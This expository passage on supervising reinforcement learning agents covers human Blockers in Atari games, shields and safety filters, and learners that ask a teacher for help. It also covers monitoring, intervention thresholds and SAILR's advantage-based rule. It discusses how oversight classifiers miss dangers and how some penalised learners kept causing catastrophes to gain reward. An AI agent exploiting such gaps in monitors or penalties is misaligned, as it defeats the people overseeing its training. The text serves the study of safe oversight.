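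| | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the preferred action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while learning continued raised the rate from about one attempt in 83 episodes to one in 13. If chance were the main cause, the rate should have fallen. Switching off learning lowered the rate both with and without the randomness. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network forgets what it learned earlier as it learns new things.

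The network uses the same weights in every situation, so each update from ordinary play can disturb what it learned about the forbidden zone. While the learner avoids the zone, it gets no new examples of what to avoid, so it gradually forgets and tries to enter the zone again. Even after the learner had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

The protected learner forgot too, but its reminders were harmless because the Blocker stopped the dangerous action and the learner was penalised just for attempting it. The penalised learner had no Blocker, so each time it forgot, it could get the same reminder only by causing another catastrophe.

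With learning and randomness switched off, the learner attempted no catastrophes. This suggests that in a game as simple as Pong, one could perhaps end supervision by freezing the learner and removing the Blocker, though the learner could not then adapt to anything new.

This is strong evidence about one game and one algorithm, which learned from its latest play and stored no old experience. A learner that regularly replayed its old catastrophes might better retain what it learned from them. The Space Invaders learner stored a million past steps, and its catastrophes also persisted. But its penalty for a catastrophe was no larger than an ordinary reward, so it may have kept causing some because doing so increased its total reward.

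### The cost of 4.5 hours of watching

Saunders and colleagues were less optimistic about the human labour. They estimate the time $C$ that a person has to spend watching as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

Here $t$ is the average time the person takes over one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. In Pong, $t$ was 0.8 seconds, $\rho$ was 166 and $N$ was 120:

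$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936 \text{ seconds, or about 4.4 hours}$$

The figure is low because the learner was so reckless at the start that the person saw a catastrophic attempt every 166 observations. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned to avoid the zone, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had begun with a learner that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken

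$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ seconds, or about 110 days}$$

That is 110 days of continuous watching, or about 330 eight-hour shifts, to train a classifier to recognize when a paddle is too near the bottom of the screen. The penalty makes this worse because it teaches the learner to stop producing the examples the classifier needs.

Something similar happened in Space Invaders. After the person blocked the learner from shooting the left barrier, the learner stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for examples under those two would take about 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

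They suggest going further and using learners that seek out catastrophes early, while the person is there to block them. A classifier that needed fewer examples would also help, as would a system that called the person only when the learner approached danger or somewhere unfamiliar. Such a system would have to be extremely reliable, because if it failed to flag a new kind of catastrophe, no person would be there to block it and the classifier would not have been trained to.

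Harder games would need far more watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, a learner of the time might take 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing it would take a year or more. At Pong's rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years.

In robotics, Liu et al. (2026) write in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that the need for constant human vigilance still limits how long and on what scale people can train robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) extends the idea behind the Blocker by training an automated agent to decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, with a person only as a backup.

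### Later comparisons of blocking and penalties

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues wrote that having a human ready to intervene was then the only way to prevent every catastrophe in model-free learning. Later researchers have mostly compared penalties with automated blocking, and have also examined more closely whether blocking reduces performance.

Oh and colleagues proved that blocking dangerous actions need not prevent a learner from finding the best safe policy. Their safety filter $\phi(s,a)$ takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. An action is safe if it keeps the learner in states from which it can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter returns only safe actions and leaves every safe action unchanged. The first condition makes every policy safe when it runs through the filter. The second means that the filter never interferes with a safe policy, so the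 best safe policy is still available. A learning algorithm that finds the best policy in the filtered environment has therefore also found the best safe policy, provided that the filter stays in place after training.

The theorem covers the eventual result, not the speed of learning, and it assumes a perfect filter, which is hard to achieve. Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on two driving tasks with a simulated car. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a safe state such as a stop. With this filter, there were no violations in five training runs on each task. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods, one with a cost budget and one that ended the episode after a violation. The filtered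 learners scored at least as well as the unfiltered ones.

Ending the episode is a mild penalty, because the learner loses only its future rewards, so this was a weak test of penalising. Oh and colleagues also trained the filters beforehand in a simulator. The zero therefore includes only violations that occurred while the car learned its task, not any that occurred while the filters were being trained.

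Brorholt and colleagues compared their shield with a learner that received strong penalties. The difference was greatest in two of their five environments. In crossroads, the learner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. The penalised learner's final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, while the shielded learner's was never unsafe. In the other environment, the learner visits checkpoints near a gravity well. There, the penalised learner's final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes and the shielded learner's in about 4%.

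The penalised learners also earned more reward, not counting the penalties: 9.57 against 5.12 at the crossroads, and 30.35 against 8.27 near the gravity well. Brorholt and colleagues explain that frequent rewards on the risky route outweighed the occasional disaster. This failure differs from the one in Pong, because these learners kept a separate table entry for each state and action and so had no shared weights through which to forget.

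A larger penalty might have changed that. But the shield could fail in the same way if its lookahead was too short. When Brorholt and colleagues limited the lookahead to 75 steps or fewer at the crossroads, the shielded learner also took the dangerous road and was unsafe in the same share of episodes, 40.1%.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found that unshielded learners kept violating safety requirements in two small grid worlds. In one, the learner crossed slippery tiles beside lava and received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava. The unshielded learner reached a reasonable score but continued to slip into the lava throughout training, while the shielded learners did so only a few times. In the other world, an adversary patrolled a fixed route, and the unshielded learner never found an effective way to avoid being caught.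 The lava penalty was only as large as the reward for the goal, so this is better evidence about ordinary penalties than about enormous ones.

Blocking can also be a matter of degree. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probability of each choice by its estimated chance of being safe, then rescales the results to add up to one. If a learner is equally likely to choose two routes, and their estimated chances of being safe are 0.9 and 0.1, it will take the safer route 90% of the time. On one map of a simulated city, this reduced violations by 79% compared with a penalised learner, and by 99% when the safety estimates came from training beforehand.

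On a larger map, the penalised learner had few violations but never learned to complete the task, while the shielded learner did complete it. A low count of violations is therefore not enough to show that a penalty has worked, since a learner can also avoid violations by making little progress on the task.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe one way in which this can happen. Suppose a learner has to walk along a corridor and go down a staircase at the end. In the corridor, "descend" is useless, so each update makes it less likely. Because the network shares its weights between situations, "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, which the learner has not yet reached. Under their assumptions, if there are $n$ actions, the probability of descending when the learner arrives is at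 most

$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

where $K$ is the total suppression that has built up during training. With ten actions and $K = 5$, that is less than one in a thousand. If the system instead removes "descend" from the choices wherever it is invalid, those situations produce no update against it, and the probability at the staircase survives.

Most of the actions in this work are pointless rather than dangerous, although its definition of an invalid action includes catastrophic ones such as walking into lava. The same mechanism could affect the robot, since many penalties for moving right along the open edge might make it reluctant to move right anywhere, including the one place where it has to. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) traces the general problem to penalties combining a fixed fact, whether an action is permitted, with rewards that vary by chance in a single number.

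Blocking has a corresponding weakness because the learner may never find out why its actions were blocked. Zabounidis and colleagues report that a learner trained with invalid actions removed fails when they become available again, because it never learned to tell valid actions from invalid ones. While the blocks are still in place, they therefore train the network to predict which actions are valid. The learner scored 43.2 using those predictions and 43.9 using the true list of valid actions.

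## Teachers that answer when asked or only watch

The researchers who supervised the Atari games had to look at every frame, although most frames held no danger. They could have watched far less if the learner had asked for help when it needed it, or if a program had kept records for them to read later. But a learner that asks for help has to recognise danger itself, and a teacher who reads records later can respond only after the action.

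### Deciding when to ask

Clouse's 1997 learner used a single setting, the confidence parameter, to decide when to ask. García and Fernández's survey describes two strategies in which he used it. In the uniform strategy, the parameter set the percentage of time steps on which the learner asked, and the requests were spread evenly over training. This gives little protection unless the learner asks very often. Without help, the robot exploring along the open edge has about a 14% chance of falling in one crossing. If it asks on a tenth of its steps, the chance drops only to about 13%, because it still makes most of its random moves on steps when it doesn't ask.

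In the uncertainty strategy, the learner asked the teacher for an action when the highest and lowest Q-values in its current state were close together. The strategy treated a small gap as a sign that the learner was uncertain which action was best. The learner then carried out the teacher's action as if it had chosen that action itself, and used the resulting reward to update its policy.

This works at the beginning, when all the estimates are equally worthless, but García and Fernández point out that it misleads in mazes. Most squares in a maze connect to each other, so a wrong move usually only adds the time needed to go back, and the Q-values are close even for a learner that knows the maze perfectly. Suppose a robot is nine moves from a reward of 10, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A step towards the goal is worth $0.99^8 \times 10$, or about 9.23. A step away adds two moves and is worth $0.99^{10}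 \times 10$, or about 9.04. The gap is only 2%, so the robot may keep asking for advice it doesn't need.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. After a few lucky crossings along the open edge, the robot's estimate is high for "forward" and still 0 for "right", which it has never tried. The wide gap between the two estimates stops it from asking, even though it has no data about the drop.

A learner can also ask the teacher for help when it predicts a specific danger. Geramifard and colleagues gave their learner a function that checks whether an action is safe, and the learner called the teacher when the check failed. García and Fernández object that the method requires someone to specify the forbidden states correctly and assumes at least partial knowledge of how the system behaves.

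### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, use unfamiliarity as the signal instead. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, keeps a memory of cases. Each case contains a state, the action to take there and an estimate of the state's value. In a new state $s$, the learner finds the nearest stored state and measures the distance $d$ to it. The risk is then

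$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is a fixed threshold. If the risk is 0, the state counts as known, and the learner takes the stored action with a little random noise added, in case a slightly different action works better. If the risk is 1, the learner asks the teacher, which in these experiments is an existing controller that performs the task safely but not very well. After a good episode, the learner adds the unfamiliar states and the teacher's answers to its memory, so the known region gradually grows.

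Asking in this way works better than copying the teacher from recordings. García and Fernández stored everything the teacher did in 100 episodes of a simulated helicopter task. The resulting policy had 600,000 cases and still crashed the helicopter continuously, because small errors added up and took it into states the recordings didn't cover. A learner that can ask the teacher gets an answer in those states. On a simulated parking task, such a learner needed the teacher for almost no steps after 40 to 50 attempts, and it hit nothing while learning to imitate the teacher.

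The method depends on nearby states needing similar actions, and on a sensible value of $\theta$. García and Fernández set $\theta$ to the average distance between consecutive states when the teacher performs the task alone. If $\theta$ is too large, the learner treats unfamiliar states as known and doesn't ask the teacher.

Even a sensible threshold can make the learner ask too late. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a helicopter that first reaches an unknown state when it is about to crash. The teacher's advice then only postpones the crash. They therefore replaced the sudden step from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises gradually:

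$$\varrho(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(d-\theta)/\theta}}$$

Here $\varrho(s)$ is the probability of following the teacher, and a smaller $k$ makes the curve flatter. Because the curve gives only a 50% chance of asking at $d = \theta$, García and Fernández also shift it left by $\theta/k$. (Their printed formula reverses the sign of this shift, but their description and results fit a shift to the left.) They call the new algorithm PR-SRL.

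Suppose the robot knows a strip of the table that ends 33 centimetres from the drop, and $\theta$ is 30 centimetres. It rolls out of the strip towards the drop at 30 centimetres per second and chooses a new action every 5 centimetres. It needs 4.5 centimetres to stop. With $k = 6$, its chance of asking at each point is:

| Distance from known strip | Distance to drop | Step | Sigmoid | Shifted sigmoid |
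|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 28 cm | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 cm | 23 cm | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| 15 cm | 18 cm | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 20 cm | 13 cm | 0% | 12% | 27% |
| 25 cm | 8 cm | 0% | 27% | 50% |
| 30 cm | 3 cm | 100% | 50% | 73% |

With the step, the robot is certain to ask, but only when it has 3 centimetres left, which is too late to stop. With the sigmoid, it has about a 40% chance of asking at one of the first five points, while braking still works. The shifted sigmoid raises this to about 70%, if the teacher keeps control until the robot has stopped.

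With $k = 3$ the chance would be about 93%, but the robot would call the teacher on 12% of steps even in states exactly like its stored ones. With $k = 1$ it would call on half of those steps. A learner that asks this often is safer but has less opportunity to improve on its teacher.

García and Fernández found the same trade-off in simulation. Their main test was to keep a helicopter hovering in wind, a task with 12 state variables. Over 5,000 episodes, PR-SRL with the shifted curve never crashed when $k$ was 1, 3 or 6, but sometimes crashed when $k$ was 12, where the curve is close to a step. At $k = 6$ it scored about as well as PI-SRL, which did crash. The results were similar in a business simulator, where failure meant bankruptcy.

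These results depended on a safe teacher. When García and Fernández used one that occasionally crashed, PR-SRL still learned to fly well and crashed less often than its teacher, but it did not avoid every crash. With a teacher that crashed constantly, the learner's performance also fell sharply.

### The learner that doesn't know it needs help

The main objection to help on request is that a learner can be confident and wrong. The distance test helps when the learner's mistakes happen in unfamiliar states, but it can also be wrong in states that look familiar. If the robot's camera doesn't show the edge, for example, a square beside the drop looks just like one in the middle of the table. Two positions a centimetre apart can also need opposite actions, which breaks the assumption that nearby states need similar ones.

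PI-SRL and PR-SRL also share a weakness with Rosenstein and Barto's visit counts: an action can be dangerous even in a familiar state. García and Fernández limit this danger by keeping the random noise in the learner's actions small, which also limits how much the learner can discover.

Plaut and colleagues give a partial theoretical answer. In their model, the learner receives an input $x_t$ at each step, then either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor (their term for the teacher). Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$, which the learner never observes. The goal is a learner that is almost as safe as the mentor over the whole run and asks on a shrinking share of steps.

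Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and makes one of two actions slightly risky in each, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the learner in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them, which adds up to about 450,000 wrong guesses. If a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

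The learner can do better under two assumptions. The first is local generalization, which means that the mentor's action for a similar input is nearly as safe as the mentor's action for the present one:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $L$ limits how quickly the risk can grow as the inputs become less similar. For instance, if the robot uses advice it received one centimetre away, the added risk is at most $L$ times one centimetre.

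The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. Either the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or it must have a finite VC dimension and the inputs must not be too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of behaviour the class can produce.

Their algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and usually follows one chosen at random in proportion to the weights. It asks for help in two situations:

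- On a fixed fraction of steps, it asks at random, however confident it is. Candidate policies that disagree with the mentor's answer lose weight.
- It also asks when the present input is too far from every earlier input for which it has recorded the mentor choosing the action it now proposes.

The random questions resemble Clouse's uniform strategy, and they correct a learner that is confident but wrong. If a mistaken policy has gained a large weight, the mentor's answers will eventually reduce it. The distance test depends on the proposed action as well as the position. Suppose the robot proposes "right" beside the drop, where the mentor has only said "forward" or "left". The position is familiar, but the nearest place where the mentor said "right" is far away, so the robot asks.

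The random questions limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the distance test limits how dangerous each one can be. Over $T$ steps, with inputs described by $n$ numbers, the added chance of catastrophe shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps with $n = 1$ gives an added risk of about 1% and 100,000 questions. With $n = 12$, as in the helicopter task, the added risk is about 58%, with 760,000 questions. These figures show only roughly how the bounds scale, but they suggest that the guarantee would take a very long time to become useful for a complicated machine.

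The algorithm is also impractical to run as written, because it must keep a weight for every candidate policy. One version has up to $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ candidates, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\varepsilon$ sets how closely they approximate the full class. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $d = 5$, this limit is about $10^{28}$.

Like the standard model of online learning, Plaut and colleagues' model compares the learner and the mentor on the same inputs, so a learner that asks for help after it can no longer recover may look no worse than its mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* addresses this by comparing the learner with a mentor who starts from the same state and acts independently from there. In this setting, the learner must earn reward as well as stay safe, with no resets and infinitely many possible states. Under similar assumptions, both the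 average reward it loses per step relative to the mentor and its rate of asking go to zero.

Earlier work by Kosoy reached a stronger result in a more limited setting, with finitely many states and hypotheses about the environment. A learner in this setting can eventually do better than a cautious mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

These results answer the objection only if their assumptions hold. Both models assume that the mentor's action depends only on what the learner observes. If the camera doesn't show the edge, the mentor may give different answers for two inputs that look identical to the robot, and no measure of distance can separate them. The mentor must also be safe, because a robot that matches a mentor who drives off the table will drive off it too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better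 to avoid the application.

The teacher also has no time limit for answering. A stationary robot can wait while the teacher thinks, but a helicopter has to keep flying. García and Fernández used automatic controllers as teachers partly because a task may require an answer every few seconds for hours.

### What monitoring requires

A teacher who only watches doesn't depend on the learner to ask for help. But monitoring is useful only if the records are complete, there is a test for detecting problems, and someone has the duty and power to respond.

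The record should include every state, proposed action, executed action and reward, along with the version of the policy that made each choice. Returns alone are not enough. The robot's return is about 5.9 on the route along the open edge and about 4.3 on the railed route, so a supervisor who saw only returns would think the robot did better on the dangerous one.

For the same reason, the test for trouble shouldn't depend only on the return. One version of Walsh and colleagues' method compares the learner's average return with the teacher's, which can show that the learner is performing poorly but not that it is passing too close to the drop. Counting falls isn't enough either. If the robot falls once in 1,000 crossings, there is about a 61% chance that 500 crossings will include no falls. Close calls are more common, so they give an earlier warning. If the robot comes within 5 centimetres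 of the drop on one crossing in 20, the same 500 crossings will include about 25 close calls. However, Plaut and colleagues note that close calls are detectable only in some cases, and that observing the exact probability of catastrophe seems unrealistic.

Finally, somebody has to read the results and be able to pause training, change the reward or restore an earlier policy. How quickly that person responds matters as much as how good the test is. If a simulated robot makes a crossing every ten seconds and someone checks the log once a day, up to 8,640 crossings can pass before anyone reacts. At one fall per 1,000 crossings, that is about nine falls, which matter little in a simulator.

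### What monitoring is good for

Monitoring is sensible when harm is reversible, especially in simulation. The learner can make mistakes and learn from them, while the teacher looks for patterns over many episodes instead of judging each action as it happens.

Watching without intervening also shows what the learner would do if left alone. If a teacher stops the robot 8 centimetres from the drop, nobody finds out whether it was about to brake. Recording the proposed action as well as the executed one helps, but only up to the first correction. After that, the robot is in a state it might never have reached alone, so its later proposals no longer show how an unsupervised crossing would have gone.

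García and Fernández relied on this kind of observation when they compared values of $k$. They let the simulated helicopter crash and counted the failures, which showed that $k = 12$ was unsafe. They could also see how the requests for help had gone wrong. In an average episode of 6,000 steps with the shifted curve and $k = 12$, the learner followed the teacher on about 739 steps in known states, where it didn't need to, and explored on about 47 steps in unknown states, where it should have asked. Without the shift, it made the second, more dangerous error about 122 times. The crash count alone would not have shown that the learner was asking too little in unknown states.

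Records also help trace a failure to a mistake made many steps earlier. If the robot falls, the last action in the log may be a correct attempt to brake, and the mistake may be the decision to speed up half a second before. Someone who works backwards through the log can find that decision and change the reward, the threshold for asking, or the point at which a future teacher should step in.

None of this protects the learner during the episode that reveals the problem. A record of close calls can prevent a later catastrophe if someone acts on it in time, but some catastrophes happen without any close calls beforehand. For example, the robot can keep perfectly to its route over many crossings and then take a single random "right" at the edge.

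## When to step in: rules for risk and for poor performance

To stop a harmful move, a teacher has to pick it out from thousands of harmless ones before it reaches the motors. The test the teacher uses is called the intervention rule. It may be a written formula or just a person's feeling that something is about to go wrong.

### A score and a threshold

Most written rules give the proposed action a score and compare the score with a threshold:

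$$I(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h(s,a) > \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h(s,a)$ is the score for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\eta$ is the threshold. As in Peng and colleagues' formula, the teacher takes over when $I$ is 1.

The score must depend on both the state and the action. In the last position before the drop, "right" destroys the robot and "left" moves it away from danger, so a rule that used only the position would have to block both or allow both. A rule that used only the action would forbid "right" everywhere on the table.

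The teacher also needs a test for giving control back. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) writes this test as a separate function. Before a takeover, the learner can use only the state and its own proposed action, but once a person is in control, it can also compare its proposal with what the person is doing.

### Danger and lack of progress

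A risk trigger estimates the chance that an action will lead to a forbidden state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) describes robots that track a set of states in which unsafe behaviour is unlikely. When a robot reaches the boundary of this set, it stops exploring the task and starts a recovery manoeuvre.

A performance trigger responds to a low return, a falling value or a lack of progress. One way to measure progress is to compare the value of the present state with the value $k$ steps earlier, and to intervene if the gain is below some minimum $\delta$:

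$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k}) < \delta$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, each useful move towards the far end of the table raises the value by about 11%. If the robot bumps into the books five times in a row, the value does not rise, so a trigger with $k = 5$ fires.

A performance trigger can usually wait, because a delay only wastes time. The robot may find its own way around the books, and it learns more if it does. Waiting also makes it easier to tell trouble from exploration. A robot with perfect estimates and ε = 0.1 still makes a wrong move on 7.5% of its steps, because it explores on purpose. Five wrong moves in a row would happen by chance only about twice in a million attempts, so they are a much better sign of trouble than a single wrong move.

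A teacher that steps in because of risk cannot wait for proof that an action is dangerous, because the proof would be the harm itself, such as a fall. It has to act on a prediction while the harm can still be prevented, and accept that many of the actions it stops would have been harmless.

Neither trigger can replace the other. A robot driving along the open edge makes steady progress, so the performance trigger does not fire before a random move sends it over. A risk trigger would let the robot drive in circles beside the rail indefinitely. Both triggers fire together only when poor performance is itself dangerous, as when a helicopter fails to regain height.

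### How early the teacher has to act

Abel and colleagues point out that a slow car can avoid an obstacle by braking at the last second, while someone supervising a fast one has to recognise the danger much sooner. The distance at which the teacher must act is

$$d = v\,t + b$$

where $v$ is the speed towards the danger, $t$ is the time the teacher needs to respond and $b$ is the braking distance. Suppose a faster robot rolls towards the drop at 0.5 metres per second and needs 0.1 metres to brake. A person who takes 1.2 seconds to notice the danger and press a button has to begin at

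$$0.5 \times 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 \text{ metres}$$

from the edge. A controller that needs 0.05 seconds can wait until

$$0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.125 \text{ metres}$$

The person and the controller can both keep the robot on the table. But if the table is one metre wide, the person has to stop every approach to the edge that goes more than 30 centimetres from the rail, whereas the controller can let the robot go 87.5 centimetres. The robot can therefore explore less of the table under the person, who reacts more slowly.

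Slowing the robot to 0.25 metres per second cuts its braking distance to a quarter, or 2.5 centimetres, and lets the person wait until the robot is 32.5 centimetres from the edge before stepping in. The system can also hold each proposed action until the person approves it, but only where the task allows a delay, as in Saunders and colleagues' slowed-down Atari games.

The distances above are for a robot heading straight for the drop. A robot driving parallel to the edge is not approaching it, but if it can turn and speed up within one step, a cautious teacher has to allow for that.

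### Misses and false alarms

No rule for stepping in is perfectly accurate. If the teacher lowers the threshold for stepping in, it misses fewer dangerous actions but stops more harmless ones. How much each kind of error matters depends on how often the learner proposes dangerous actions.

Suppose a rule misses 1% of dangerous actions and stops 5% of harmless ones. One learner proposes a dangerous action once in 166 steps, and another does so once in 100,000. These are roughly the rates of the Pong learner at the start of its training and after 200,000 frames. Over 100,000 steps, the expected results are:

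| | Reckless learner | Careful learner |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals | 602 | 1 |
| Misses | about 6 | about 0.01 |
| False alarms | about 4,970 | about 5,000 |
| Share of interventions that stop real danger | 11% | 0.02% |

As the learner improves, misses almost disappear, but the number of false alarms stays about the same because nearly all of the learner's steps were already harmless. By the end, about one intervention in 5,000 stops anything dangerous.

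Relaxing the rule at that point is risky because a careful learner can become reckless again, as the Pong learner did when it forgot what it had learned. A looser threshold might miss 10% of dangerous actions and stop only 0.5% of harmless ones. For the careful learner, this would mean about 500 false alarms and a 10% chance of one miss, which may be acceptable if the harm is modest. For the reckless learner, it would mean about 60 misses.

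The calculation also assumes that errors occur at random. But a classifier that fails to recognise a dangerous situation once will probably fail again whenever the learner returns to it, so the teacher may offer no protection there even if the classifier's average miss rate is low.

### Comparing an action with a backup

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) propose SAILR, a method whose risk rule measures how much more dangerous the learner's action is than handing control immediately to a backup policy, $\mu$. The backup has to be safe but doesn't have to be any good at the task. On the table, it could simply brake.

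Let $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ be the estimated chance of ending in an unsafe state if the robot takes action $a$ now and the backup controls it from then on. (Discounting makes distant harms count for less.) Let $\bar{Q}(s,\mu)$ be the estimate if the backup takes over at once. The rule blocks the action when

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta$$

The difference is called an advantage, although here a positive one means extra danger. With some invented risks and $\eta = 0.05$, the rule gives these results:

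| Situation | Proposed action | Risk with the action | Risk if the robot brakes now | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm from the drop | Forward | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Allowed |
| 8 cm from the drop | Right | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 | Blocked |
| 1 cm from the drop, rolling towards it | Right | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | Allowed |

In the last case, the rule allows the action despite its high risk because braking can no longer save the robot, so blocking the action would gain almost nothing. A rule that blocked every action with a risk above 0.05 would block every action there, including braking. If the teacher had a better backup, such as a hand below the table, the risk of handing over would be much lower and the rule would intervene.

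When the rule blocks an action during training, the backup takes control. The learner's data ends at the blocked action, with a reward of −1, as though the episode had finished there. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from this data to avoid triggering the rule.

Wagener and colleagues prove a limit on how dangerous the supervised learner can be. Leaving out a cap on the last term, it is

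$$\bar{V}^{\pi'} \le \bar{Q}(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the discounted chance of harm when the learner acts with the rule in place. $\bar{Q}(d_0,\mu)$ is the estimated risk of using the backup from the start. $\sigma$ allows for errors in the estimates, and is the most by which the estimate for an action may fall below the risk implied by the estimates one step later.

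Suppose the backup has an estimated risk of 1%, the estimates have no such error and $\gamma = 0.99$. The learner's risk is then at most 1% with $\eta = 0$, whatever it proposes, and at most 2% with $\eta = 0.0001$. With $\eta = 0.01$ the limit is 101%, which guarantees nothing, because the learner could accept a little extra danger on every step and the increments would add up. The threshold of 0.05 in the example would be far too loose for the guarantee, even though it sorted the three actions sensibly. The errors in the estimates must be just as small, since $\sigma$ enters the formula in the same way as $\eta$.

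There is also a guarantee for the learner's final policy, $\hat{\pi}$, after the rule has been removed. If that policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score on the training task, including the −1 for blocked actions, its risk is at most $\varepsilon$ above the limit just given. Its return also satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat{\pi}} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is any policy one cares to compare it with and $P(\pi^*)$ is the discounted chance that this policy would have triggered the rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If $P(\pi^*)$ is 0.1, the learner may fall short by up to 20% of that maximum. This is the price of blocking, since the learner cannot find out how good a route is if the rule always cuts it off.

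The proof needs few assumptions about the environment. Wagener and colleagues assume that the teacher knows which states are unsafe, and that a learner that enters one stays there and receives no further reward. The backup must be safe from the starting states but need not be safe from every state. The rule must also leave the learner at least one permitted action in each state. This holds when the backup chooses from the same actions as the learner and $\eta$ is not negative, because the least risky action can't be riskier than the backup. It may not hold when the backup is an external kill switch.

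Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots: a point that earned reward for circling fast but had to stay within a narrower area, and a two-legged runner that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR caused orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than three methods based on a cost budget. On the runner, a simple rule based on predicted height prevented all violations during training, but the learner was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left some states with no permitted action, so the learner had no safe alternative to learn. Rules based on predictions several steps ahead kept the runner safe after training too.

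### When a block costs the learner its best policy

False alarms do the most damage when the rule makes the same mistake every time. If a rule wrongly stops 5% of moves at random, about 74% of six-move crossings ($0.95^6$) still finish without interruption, so the learner can discover how good the route is. If the rule always stops a move that the crossing requires, no crossing finishes and the learner can't discover the route's value.

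Abel and colleagues show how a teacher with imperfect knowledge can avoid this. Suppose the teacher's estimate of each action's value, $Q_H(s,a)$, is never wrong by more than $\beta$. The teacher should permit every action that satisfies

$$Q_H(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2\beta$$

The margin is $2\beta$ because the teacher may underestimate the best action by $\beta$ and overestimate another by $\beta$. For example, a net below the open edge could make the shorter route the best, worth 5.9 against 4.3 for the railed route. With $\beta = 1$, the teacher might estimate 4.9 for the edge and 5.3 for the rail. A teacher who permitted only the action with the highest estimate would always send the robot along the rail. With a margin of 2, the teacher permits both routes, and the robot can discover which is better.

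The margin also allows some bad actions, whose true values can be up to $4\beta$ below that of the best action. Abel and colleagues state this limit for the learner's whole policy, but their proof covers only one action at a time. A learner that made the worst permitted choice at every step could lose far more in total.

Errors in the teacher's estimates matter less when an action is catastrophic. If a fall is worth −100 and the best action is worth 5.9, the gap is 105.9, so the teacher is certain to block the fall as long as its estimates are accurate to within about 26. The railed route is only 1.6 worse than the edge, so the teacher would need estimates accurate to within 0.4 to be certain of blocking it. Rough estimates are therefore enough to prevent disasters but not to correct every inefficiency, which is another reason to leave merely poor actions alone unless the poor performance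 persists.

Abel and colleagues tried both uses of blocking in simple simulations, with a program in place of the person. In a game like Pong, the program kept the paddle from exceeding a speed limit. An unsupervised learner scored nearly as well by the end of training, but its total return over all of training was about five times worse. In the other simulation, a taxi had to deliver a passenger, and the program blocked any attempt at a drop-off in the wrong place. This mistake is harmless, but blocking it greatly reduced the number of situations to explore and sped up learning. Blocking it was safe because the best policy never includes a wrong drop-off.

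### Rules in a person's head

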